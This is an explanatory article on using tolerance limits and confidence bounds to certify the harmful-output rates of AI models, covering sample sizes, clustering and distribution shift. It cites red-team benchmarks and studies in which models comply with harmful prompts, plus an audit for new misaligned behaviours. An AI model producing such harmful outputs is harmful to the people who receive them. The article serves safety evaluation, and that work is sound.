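# Statistical tolerance limits on the harmful-output rate of AI models, and what distribution shift does to them

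## What is a tolerance limit, and what does it say about harmful outputs?

A statistical tolerance limit is a boundary calculated from a sample so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the whole population lies on the safe side of it. Engineers first wanted such limits so they could vouch for mass-produced parts without measuring every one. The same arithmetic applies to the text an AI model produces. A developer can check tens of thousands of outputs before release, but users may go on to generate billions. With a tolerance limit, the developer can use the sample to make a claim about the rest, for example that, with 95% confidence, at most 1 output in 10,000 is harmful.

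### A rate needs inputs, settings and a judge

That claim is about the harmful-output rate, which is the probability that a randomly drawn output is harmful. The rate is defined only once someone has fixed where the inputs come from, how the model samples its answers and who decides what counts as harmful, so it is not a property of the model alone.

The rate of harmful outputs depends most obviously on the inputs. A model used for spreadsheet formulas will have a lower rate than the same model used on a forum about poisons. The sampling settings also matter, because a language model chooses each next word partly by chance, and the temperature setting controls how large a part chance plays. The same prompt can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the thousandth time. Standing instructions to the model and filters on its output also change the rate.

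The judge is the person or model that labels outputs as harmful or harmless. If one judge labels a vague description of lock-picking harmful and another labels it harmless, the same model will have two different harmful-output rates, even if both are calculated correctly. Evaluators also have to decide whether one output is a single reply, a whole conversation, or an hour of work by an agent (a model that uses software tools as well as writing text). The rate per reply and the rate per conversation can differ by a large factor.

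In symbols: draw an input x from a distribution P, which is a rule that gives every possible input its probability of turning up. Let the model produce an output y at fixed settings, and write J(x, y) = 1 if the judge labels the output harmful and 0 if not. The harmful-output rate is then

r(P) = Pr[ J(x, y) = 1 ].

The P in r(P) matters because r generally changes when the distribution P changes, even if the model stays the same.

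### Three limits from ten scores

Some judges give a grade instead of a verdict. A severity score is a number that rises with how harmful an output is. Suppose a judge scores ten outputs on a scale from 0 to 100 and gets

14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 22, 23, 24, 27.

The ten scores have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. Assume for convenience that the scores of all the outputs the model could produce follow a normal distribution. An analyst can then compute three different upper limits, each at 95%, which are easy to confuse. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew (2009), in *Statistical Tolerance Regions*, distinguish them using 15 measurements of lead in the air of a laboratory, and the same formulas work for severity scores.

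| Limit | What it bounds | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence limit | the mean score of all outputs | 20 + 1.833 × 4 / √10 | 22.3 |
| Upper prediction limit | the score of the next single output | 20 + 1.833 × 4 × √(1 + 1/10) | 27.7 |
| Upper tolerance limit | the scores of at least 95% of all outputs | 20 + 2.911 × 4 | 31.6 |

(The factor 1.833 comes from Student's t distribution, the usual correction for not knowing the true standard deviation. The factor 2.911 comes from standard tables of tolerance factors for ten observations.)

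The confidence limit bounds only the average severity, and an average of 22 is compatible with an occasional output at 90. With more data, this limit approaches the mean and is even less informative about the most severe outputs. The prediction limit covers one further output, so it is the right limit if there will be only one. A developer who wants to know whether nearly all outputs stay below some threshold needs the tolerance limit. It is the highest of the three because it allows for both the spread of the scores and the chance that these ten scores misrepresent that spread.

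A one-sided tolerance limit therefore carries two percentages. The content is the share of outputs that the limit covers. The confidence is the probability, over repeated samples, that the limit really does cover that share. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew write p for the content and 1 − α for the confidence, and require of the upper limit U that

Pr{ Pr( X ≤ U | sample ) ≥ p } = 1 − α.

The inner probability, the content, is over outputs X, and the outer probability, the confidence, is over the samples that the tester might have drawn. Both are 95% in the table, which can be confusing because they are chosen separately. For harmful outputs, a tester usually wants something like 99.99% content at 95% confidence.

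### From a percentile to a rate

Let q be the p-th percentile of the scores, the value that a share p of outputs does not exceed. At least a share p of outputs lies at or below U exactly when q is at most U. An upper tolerance limit is therefore an upper confidence limit on a percentile, as Krishnamoorthy and Mathew point out, and the analysis of harm rates depends on this equivalence. The 31.6 in the table is a 95% upper confidence limit on the 95th percentile of severity.

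We can also fix a threshold and find the highest content for which the tolerance limit doesn't exceed it. If "harmful" means a score above 31.6, the ten scores support the claim that at most 5% of outputs are harmful. If it means a score above 35.9, they support a claim of at most 1%, because the tolerance factor for 99% content is 3.981 and 20 + 3.981 × 4 = 35.9. Industrial hygienists use this method to bound the probability that a worker's exposure to a contaminant exceeds the legal limit.

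The 1% is questionable, though, because it depends on the assumption that severity scores follow a bell curve. None of the ten outputs scored above 27, so the data provide no direct evidence about scores around 35.9. Severity scores may well be distributed quite differently, with a great many near zero and a rare few near the top, and then the curve is wrong in the range where the harmful outputs fall.

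When each output is labeled only harmful or harmless, a tolerance limit takes the form of an upper bound on the harmful-output rate, and it doesn't require assuming a distribution curve. If a harmful output scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the p-th percentile is 0 when at least a share p of outputs is harmless, meaning the harmful-output rate is at most 1 − p. Otherwise it is 1. An upper tolerance limit of 0 with content 99.99% and confidence 95% therefore means that, with 95% confidence, the harmful-output rate is at most 0.01%.

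The early proofs assumed a population with a smooth probability density, so they did not cover a score with two possible values. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, modified the existing limits so that they hold for any distribution. With the modified limits, the confidence may be somewhat above the stated 95% instead of exactly 95%.

If the judge finds no harm in a test of 30,000 outputs, the upper bound on the harmful-output rate is about 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were above 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding no harm would be below 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, which is about 5%.

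### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method over repeated samples. If evaluators repeatedly drew 30,000 new outputs and calculated the bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true rate. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model is safe, or even that its rate is below the bound.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, each with a true rate slightly above 1 in 10,000. About 50 of them will produce no harmful outputs in 30,000, and each of those will receive an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. The other 950 or so will produce at least one harmful output and receive a higher bound, which is true. The method is therefore right for about 95% of the models, as promised, but wrong for every model that produced no harmful outputs.

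Anyone who wants a probability about one particular model has to add a prior, which is a view of how likely each rate was before the test. After 30,000 clean outputs, someone who started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would be about 95% sure of the bound. But that prior implies a 50% chance that more than half of the model's outputs are harmful, which few people would believe of a product about to go on sale. A more reasonable prior can give a probability higher or lower than 95%.

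A similar-looking but weaker guarantee is that the limits will contain a given share of the population on average. Proschan (1952), in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, distinguishes such limits from those that contain at least that share in a stated proportion of samples. In his example, an engineer measures the voltage of 30 batteries from a production line. The interval calculated to contain 95% of the line's batteries, on average over such samples, is 5.65 to 9.39 volts. To be 95% confident that an interval contains at least 80% of the batteries, the engineer needs a different calculation.

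If a method's limit covers all of a model's outputs for half of all samples and only 90% for the other half, its average coverage is 95%. But a developer who happens to draw one of the worse samples ships a model with 10% of its outputs above the limit.

The prediction limit of 27.7 from the ten severity scores covers 95% of outputs on average. This follows from a theorem by Edward Paulson, described by Proschan, that a 95% prediction limit for one future observation is the same as a limit that covers 95% of the population on average. With ten scores from a bell curve, such a limit covers less than 95% of outputs in roughly one sample out of three. The tolerance limit of 31.6 is calculated so that this happens in one sample out of twenty.

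A tolerance limit gives a guarantee for the sample in hand, in the sense that the claim holds for most of the samples one could have drawn. Machine-learning papers call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") or training-conditional guarantee. It suits a model release better than a guarantee that holds only on average over samples, because the developer runs one test and relies on its result for every later output. Proschan warns about this situation. A 50% prediction interval for the mean of a second sample is right for half of all fresh pairs of samples, but after one particular first sample, the interval need not contain half of the means from a long series of second samples.

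### Wilks, Shewhart and the 95/95 rule

Samuel Wilks, a mathematician at Princeton, founded the theory with two papers in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*: *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* (1941) and *Statistical Prediction with Special Reference to the Problem of Tolerance Limits* (1942). Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the originator of statistical quality control, prompted the work. According to Mosteller's *Wilks, S. S.* (1968), Shewhart had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, and Wilks took the word "tolerance" from manufacturing.

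Wilks used order statistics, which are the sample values sorted by size. He took the smallest and largest values as limits and could compute the chance that at least a given fraction of the population lies between them, without knowing the shape of the distribution. Mosteller gives an example with ten measurements, where the probability is 0.62 that at least 80% of the population lies between the smallest and the largest. For the ten severity scores above, that means 62% confidence that at least 80% of outputs score between 14 and 27. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), the 1942 paper also covered the probability that a given fraction of a second, finite sample falls within limits from the first. A batch of deployed outputs is such a second sample, provided it comes from the same distribution.

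An analyst who needs only an upper limit can use the largest value in the sample. In larger samples the analyst can use a lower-ranked value, and Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, states the general rule that the m-th largest value is the upper limit. With harm labels, using the m-th largest value corresponds to accepting m − 1 harmful outputs in the test.

A tolerance limit that doesn't assume a bell curve needs more data. As an upper limit with 95% content, the top score of 27 has only 40% confidence, because there is a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that all ten scores fall below the true 95th percentile. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 scores.

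The number 59 is familiar in nuclear engineering. Analysts cannot stage a loss of coolant in a working reactor, so they simulate one, and each run takes a lot of computation. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended its rules on emergency core cooling to permit realistic simulations with a stated uncertainty, as well as deliberately pessimistic ones. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, safety analysts moved towards Wilks's method after Guba and colleagues published a general framework for it. The resulting standard is the "95/95" rule, which requires 95% content at 95% confidence. Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues (2014) say order statistics are the most common way to meet it. The analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random 59 times, runs the code each time, and takes the worst result as the limit.

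That limit tends to be pessimistic. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the rule on a standard normal distribution, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645. The limit from 59 draws was 2.313, about 41% too high. For a reactor, an overestimate reduces operating margin but does not endanger anyone.

### Why small rates matter

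AI evaluators can use the confidence level of the 95/95 rule, but they can hardly use its 95% content, which would allow 1 harmful output in 20. Even very small rates add up when a model is widely used. A rate of 0.001% means 10,000 harmful outputs in a billion. The test of 30,000 outputs that found no harmful ones gives an upper bound of 0.01%, which allows up to 100,000 harmful outputs in a billion, though the true number could be far lower, or zero. To rule out numbers that large by testing alone, a developer needs a much larger test.

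The step from 30,000 outputs to a billion also assumes that the future outputs come from the same distribution as the sample, as they do in Krishnamoorthy and Mathew's definition. Evaluators draw their inputs from a source such as a list of prompts they wrote or a log of past conversations, and the distribution behind that source is the test distribution, P. The inputs the model receives in use come from the deployment distribution, Q. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

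Some shift is almost inevitable. Users write in languages that the evaluators did not think of, paste in long documents, and learn tricks from one another, and next year's users will ask about things that have not happened yet. It is also not obvious in advance whether a test will overestimate or underestimate the rate. Evaluators who fill their test with hostile prompts may find a rate far above the one in ordinary use, while a test that misses a small group of unusual users may give a rate far below it. The 95% confidence applies to r(P), but the developer wants to know r(Q).

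## How many harmless outputs are needed to certify a given rate?

Suppose for now that the test and deployment distributions are the same, so the tested outputs differ only by chance from the ones users will see. If a test finds no harmful outputs, the number of outputs needed to certify a rate with 95% confidence is about three divided by that rate, which is 300 for a rate of 1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. Each harmful output found raises the number needed.

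### When the test finds no harm

Let r be the true harmful-output rate. A single output is harmless with probability 1 − r. If the outputs are independent, so that one harmful output makes the next neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply, and n outputs are all harmless with probability

(1 − r)^n.

Take n = 299. If the true rate is 0.1%, all 299 outputs are harmless 74% of the time, so a clean test is no surprise. At a rate of 1% it happens 5% of the time, and at 2% only 0.2% of the time. The tester takes as the upper bound the rate at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5%, because at any higher rate a clean test would be rarer still. Setting (1 − r)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

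n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), or, solved for the rate, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a rate of 1%, n is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which the tester rounds up to 299.

ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r when r is small, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/r, or r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

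| Rate to certify at 95% confidence | Outputs needed, all harmless | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 |

Certifying a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many outputs. A person judging one output a minute would need about 25 working years for the last row, so testers at this scale rely on automated judges or on methods that look for rare harms more efficiently than random sampling. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra outputs. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%, so going from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more outputs.

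Most public safety tests are small, which puts them near the top of the table. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations, report that the commonly used datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers use subsets as small as 40. With one output per prompt, a clean result (no harmful outputs) on 500 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.6%. The bound is 3% for 100 prompts and 7.2% for 40. For AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate on such requests were 0.1%, a test of that size would still come out clean 59% of the time. Kaur therefore wants laboratories to publish the bound as well as the fact that they saw no harmful outputs, which seems right, since the bound is easy to compute.

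A developer's concern is that a good model may fail the test. Suppose the goal is to certify a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 by observing no harmful outputs in 30,000. A model with half that rate, 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of passing. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the model needs a true rate of about 1 in 585,000, nearly sixty times lower than the rate the test certifies.

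### Allowing for a few harmful outputs

A larger test can tolerate some harm and still support the same claim. The reasoning is as before, except that the tester now asks how likely it is to see k harmful outputs or fewer. The upper bound is the rate r at which that probability is 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i) = 0.05.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n outputs are harmful. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and the solution is called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0, only the first term, (1 − r)^n, remains, which gives the equation already solved. With k = 1, there are two terms. If the rate is 1%, a test of 473 outputs has a 0.9% chance of finding no harmful outputs and a 4.1% chance of finding exactly one. These add up to 5%, so a tester who finds one harmful output in 473 can certify a rate of 1%.

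| Harmful outputs found | Outputs needed to certify 1% | Outputs needed to certify 0.01% | Upper bound if the test had 30,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 | 0.010% (1 in 10,000) |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 | 0.016% (1 in 6,300) |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 | 0.021% (1 in 4,800) |
| 10 | about 1,690 | about 170,000 | 0.057% (1 in 1,800) |

At the 1% level, the first harmful output raises the number of outputs the tester needs by 174, and the second raises it by another 155. The bound also gets closer to the observed rate as the number of harmful outputs grows, going from 4.7 times that rate with one harmful output to 1.7 times with ten.

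A larger test that allows some harmful outputs is less likely to fail a model with a low harmful-output rate. The model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 has a 22% chance of passing the test that allows no harmful outputs, but a 77% chance of passing a test of 170,000 outputs that allows ten. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing either test. That 5% holds only if the tester chooses the test size and the number of harmful outputs allowed before seeing any results.

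### One-sided and two-sided limits

Some papers report a two-sided interval, which has both a lower and an upper limit. A 95% two-sided interval splits the 5% error equally between the two limits, so the right-hand side of the equation for the upper limit becomes 0.025. The upper limit is therefore a 97.5% upper bound, which is higher than the one-sided 95% bound from the same data.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the two-sided form in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They sample many answers to one fixed prompt and bound the probability that the model answers it harmfully. When no answer is harmful, their upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the total error. With α = 5%, that is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for the one-sided form. The limit is 0.0123% for 30,000 harmless outputs, and reaching 0.01% takes 36,887 instead of 29,956.

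The gap between one-sided and two-sided bounds narrows with more failures but doesn't vanish. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude 2 model, 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that the judge rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur gives the exact 95% interval as 0.33% to 3.09%, while the one-sided 95% bound from the same counts is about 2.8%. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing two models has to check that their bounds are of the same kind.

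Confidence levels also vary between papers. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses one-sided bounds at 90% confidence. At that level, 45 samples with no failures are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5%, while 59 are needed at 95% confidence. For 300 samples, the paper's upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.8% with no failures, 1.3% with one and 5.1% with ten.

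### The same numbers from severity scores

The 59 in the first table is also the number of runs in the 95/95 rule for reactor simulations, because both come from the same equation. Wilks derived it from scores rather than labels.

Let q be the 99th percentile of the model's severity scores, and suppose the tester takes the highest of n scores as the upper tolerance limit. The limit is too low if it falls below q, which happens only if every score falls below q. Each score does so with probability 0.99, so the limit is too low with probability 0.99^n. To bring this down to 5%, the tester needs 299 scores.

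The tester may prefer the second-highest score, perhaps because the highest looks like a freak. That limit falls below q if at most one score in the sample reaches q. In general the m-th highest score is too low with probability

Σ (from i = 0 to m − 1) C(n, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(n − i),

which is the left-hand side of the Clopper–Pearson equation with r = 1% and k = m − 1. The sample sizes are therefore the same: the highest of 299 scores, the second-highest of 473, the third-highest of 628. For 95% content, the documentation of the statistical software OpenTURNS, OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method*, lists the highest of 59, the second-highest of 93 and the third-highest of 124.

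A tester who certifies a rate from labels is thus computing Wilks's limit on a scale with two values. Labels require the tester to decide what counts as harmful before the test, whereas with full scores the tester can use the highest score in the sample as the threshold. If the highest of 299 scores is 62, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of outputs score above 62, without having decided in advance whether 62 is bad. If the tester had fixed a threshold of 50 before the test and one score had exceeded it, 299 outputs would not have been enough to certify 1% at that threshold.

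The formula also explains why Hallee and Metzroth found the 95/95 rule pessimistic. On average, the j-th lowest of n scores covers a share j/(n + 1) of the population. The highest of 59 scores covers 98.3% on average, well above the 95% the rule requires. This surplus protects against unlucky samples and shrinks as samples grow. According to OpenTURNS, an analyst with 286 values can use the 278th lowest, which covers 96.9% on average.

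### Why ordinary error bars fail for rare harms

Most error bars on AI evaluations come from a different method. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve approximately, so analysts take the observed rate and add a multiple of its standard error. For an observed rate p in n outputs, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

If the test finds no harmful outputs, the estimated rate p is 0 and so is its standard error. A confidence interval based on that standard error then runs from 0 to 0, even though the test hasn't proved that the model is never harmful.

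Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small evaluations. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Like those intervals, it fails when a test produces no harmful outputs, since resampling 30,000 harmless outputs can never produce a harmful one.

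The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all success rates, and the error is concentrated near 0 and 100%. At a true harmful-output rate of 1%, a test of 100 outputs finds no harmful ones 37% of the time, and each such test yields the empty interval. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues direct their warning at evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, but they decline to name a safe size. For rare harms, even 30,000 outputs can be too few, because the accuracy of the normal bound depends on how many of them are harmful. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester expects three harmful outputs. About 20% of the time the test finds none or one, and the normal upper bound then lies below the true rate. A nominal 95% bound therefore has a real confidence of about 80%.

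For general use, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval, a corrected form of the normal interval, over Clopper–Pearson, which they find wider than necessary. After 30,000 outputs, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is never below 0.00998%, so for any model with a lower true rate the bound is right every time rather than 95% of the time. That caution is worth having for certification, because Clopper–Pearson keeps to the stated confidence at every true rate, while Wilson's method only comes close to it on average over many possible rates. After a test of n outputs with none harmful, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, or 0.0090% for 30,000 outputs. A model with a true rate just above that would pass 6.7% of the time, more often than the 5% the tester meant to allow.

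### What a Bayesian bound adds and assumes

To turn a prior into a bound, analysts usually work with the Beta distribution, a family of curves over rates from 0 to 100% with two parameters. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After k harmful outputs in n, it becomes

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

and the Bayesian upper bound is the 95th percentile of that curve. For a clean test the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), the zero-failure formula with one extra harmless output. A tester with a uniform prior thus needs 298 clean outputs for 1%, where the earlier method needed 299.

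This near-agreement occurs only with the uniform prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 100%. If all n outputs are harmless, it gives a bound of about 1.9/n, so 30,000 outputs yield 0.0064% instead of 0.01%. Statisticians regard both priors as neutral, but the Jeffreys bound is about a third lower.

The Jeffreys prior can also be used to estimate the rate itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, estimates the rate of a behavior seen K times in N samples as (K + ½)/(N + 1), the mean of the posterior distribution under that prior. A behavior that never appeared in 30,000 outputs gets an estimate of about 1 in 60,000 rather than zero. This is a best guess and does not set an upper limit on the rate.

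A tester with real prior knowledge can certify a lower rate. Suppose the previous version of a model also produced no harmful outputs in a test of 30,000, and the tester counts those outputs in full. The bound for the new version then drops to 0.005%, as if its test had been twice as large. But half of the evidence comes from a different model, and if the update made the new version worse, the bound won't reflect that. Bowyer and colleagues point out that informative priors give tighter intervals but are hard to justify, since the analyst rarely knows the right one.

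One can compare two particular rates without a full prior. Kaur does this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under the other. A test of 30,000 outputs has a 5% chance of finding none harmful if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 22% chance if it is 1 in 20,000, a ratio of about 0.22. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should still give the higher one a probability of 18% after such a test.

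Kaur also shows how the size of a test could depend on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the evidence must bring the odds of safety to 100 to 1 before release makes sense. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000 and the safe rate is half that, this takes 92,097 clean outputs, about three times as many as the rule of three requires. If the safe rate is instead nearly zero, the developer needs only half as many outputs.

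### A threshold for behaviors that nobody has named yet

All these bounds concern a harm that the tester has defined in advance. Developers also worry about kinds of misbehavior that they have not thought of and have no judge for. OpenAI preregistered a hypothesis about such misbehavior in its language model GPT-5.4, which means it recorded the hypothesis publicly before looking at the results. The hypothesis was that no new type of misaligned behavior occurs in ChatGPT conversations at or above a certain rate, called the detectable-incidence threshold.

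The simplest such threshold comes from reversing the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. But an auditor who does not know what to look for may well overlook a single odd conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore assume only that their audit finds every new type that occurs at least m = 10 times in the sample.

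A type then escapes if it occurs nine times or fewer. The researchers also want protection against missing any of several new types, not just one. They assume that there are at most M = 10 of them and divide the total error of α = 5% by that number, which leaves 0.5% for each type. If each of ten types has at most a 0.5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is at most 5%, whether or not the types tend to occur together. The threshold θ is the lowest rate that satisfies

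Σ (from i = 0 to m − 1) C(N, i) × θ^i × (1 − θ)^(N − i) ≤ α / M.

This is the Clopper–Pearson equation again, with nine observed occurrences and an error of 0.5%. A count that averages 20 falls below ten in about one sample in 200, so the solution is the rate that would produce 20 occurrences in the sample on average. OpenAI's sample had N ≈ 700,000 conversations, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 0.00286%, which the researchers round to 0.003%.

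For a threshold of 0.003%, the correction for several types raises the number of conversations needed from about 520,000 to about 667,000. Without the correction, an average of 15.7 occurrences would be enough.

The claim depends more on how well the audit spots unfamiliar behavior than on the assumed number of new types. If there were up to 100 new types instead of 10, the threshold would rise only to about 0.0034%. If the audit needed 50 occurrences to notice a pattern instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 0.010%, three and a half times its original value. Williams and colleagues have one retrospective success to show that the audit can spot unfamiliar behavior, and they call this limited evidence. Even if both assumptions hold, a behavior just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

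## What can make the bound wrong even when deployment matches the test?

Besides a match between test and deployment, the bounds so far assume that the outputs are independent, that the tester fixes the model and the test size before seeing any results, and that the judge labels every output correctly. If one of these assumptions fails, the formulas still return a number that looks just as precise.

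### A hundred answers to the same prompt

The zero-failure formula assumes that every output comes from its own draw of a prompt, so the bound can be wrong when a tester generates several answers to each prompt. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts from the test distribution and generates 100 answers to each, and the judge finds no harm in any of the 30,000 outputs. Putting n = 30,000 into the formula gives an upper bound of 0.01%, but that calculation multiplies 30,000 probabilities as if the tester had drawn 30,000 prompts instead of 300.

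Imagine that 0.5% of prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. The harmful-output rate is then 0.5%, fifty times the supposed bound. The test still comes out clean whenever the tester happens to draw none of the bad prompts, which has a probability of 0.995^300, or 22%. Generating more answers per prompt doesn't help, because a harmless prompt stays harmless however often the tester repeats it. The chance of a clean test falls to 5% only when bad prompts make up

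1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

of the distribution. The test therefore supports a bound near 1%, a hundred times higher than 0.01%.

That 1% holds however harm is spread over the prompts. If the tester kept only the first answer to each prompt, there would be 300 independent outputs, and a clean result on those is enough to certify 0.99%. The other 29,700 outputs can lower the bound, but by how much depends on something the tester doesn't know. Suppose a share c of prompts is vulnerable, each answer to a vulnerable prompt is harmful with probability h, and the other prompts are always safe. A vulnerable prompt shows no harm in 100 answers with probability (1 − h)^100, so the largest c compatible with a clean test solves

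( 1 − c × [1 − (1 − h)^100] )^300 = 0.05,

and the bound on the harmful-output rate is c × h.

| Chance of harm per answer on a vulnerable prompt (h) | Largest share of vulnerable prompts (c) | Upper bound on the rate | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 100 | 300 |
| 10% | 0.99% | 0.099% | about 11 | about 2,800 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.016% | about 2 | about 15,000 |
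| 0.1% | 10.4% | 0.010% | about 1.1 | about 28,000 |

The design effect is the survey statistician's measure of this loss. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate, and with m outputs per prompt it equals

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the labels are for answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if all answers to a prompt get the same label. In the example with vulnerable prompts, ρ is almost equal to h. Dividing 30,000 by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would carry as much information. Applying the rule of three to that number roughly reproduces the bounds in the table.

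A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every label in it is the same. They have to take a value from an earlier test that found harm, or assume the worst case of 1. Using 30,000 different prompts with one answer each is simpler, and it supports the 0.01% bound for any pattern of harm.

The bound can also be wrong if the prompts aren't independent. Kaur calculates that a run with no harmful outputs on the largest of eight public test suites, with 2,100 prompts, gives a bound of 0.14%, assuming the trials are approximately independent. If such a suite consisted of 210 requests in ten wordings each, and harm depended only on the request, the bound would be 1.4%. This worry is realistic because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, widely used sets such as AdvBench consist mainly of short prompts with a very repetitive structure.

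### What repeated sampling has found

Published measurements suggest that failures cluster by prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories and put each of the 90 prompts to four language models 100 times. The models' temperature was 0, so they always picked the most likely next word. Further rounds used higher temperatures and fewer repetitions.

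A companion paper on the same experiment, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, covers a preliminary round with three answers per prompt. (It reports about 225 prompts, although 18 categories of five make 90.) Failures made up 14.4% of the answers, yet 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had none, so the other 18.3% failed in about 79% of their answers on average. If every pair had the same 14.4% chance of failing on each answer, only about 63% of pairs would have had no failures.

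This clustering is strong, but part of it comes from the design, since answers at temperature 0 are often near-copies of one another. The failures also include incoherent answers and answers that dodge a harmful request without refusing it. The 14% failure rate is more than a thousand times the 0.01% that a developer might want to certify, and rarer harms could be more or less clustered. Broadwater warns that error estimates may be too optimistic if repeated answers are correlated, and compares temperatures using intervals calculated by resampling whole prompts, which allows for the clustering.

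A model's answer to the same prompt can also get a different label when the test is repeated. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models that are small by current standards (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label. The share was 5–12% at a fixed temperature of 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. When partial compliance is merged into one of the other two labels, the average share across the four models drops from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which label it is merged into.

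A prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. The unstable prompts cluster by topic. They made up 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is too few, because a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matches the majority label only 92.5% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat prompts when trying to find the dangerous ones, but not when bounding the overall rate. One random answer to each of many random prompts gives an unbiased estimate of that rate, even if every label could have gone the other way. Repeating prompts increases the share that have failed at least once, but not the underlying rate of harmful answers.

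The test must use the same sampling settings as deployment. According to Beyer and colleagues, most research on attacks against language models is done at temperature 0, while deployed chatbots sample their answers. A model that looks safe at temperature 0 may still produce harmful answers fairly often at the deployed settings.

### Conversations as the unit

In a conversation each reply depends on the ones before it, so 50 conversations with ten replies each are not 500 independent outputs. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a whole conversation as one trial, which counts as harmful if any reply reveals the dangerous information that a simulated attacker is seeking.

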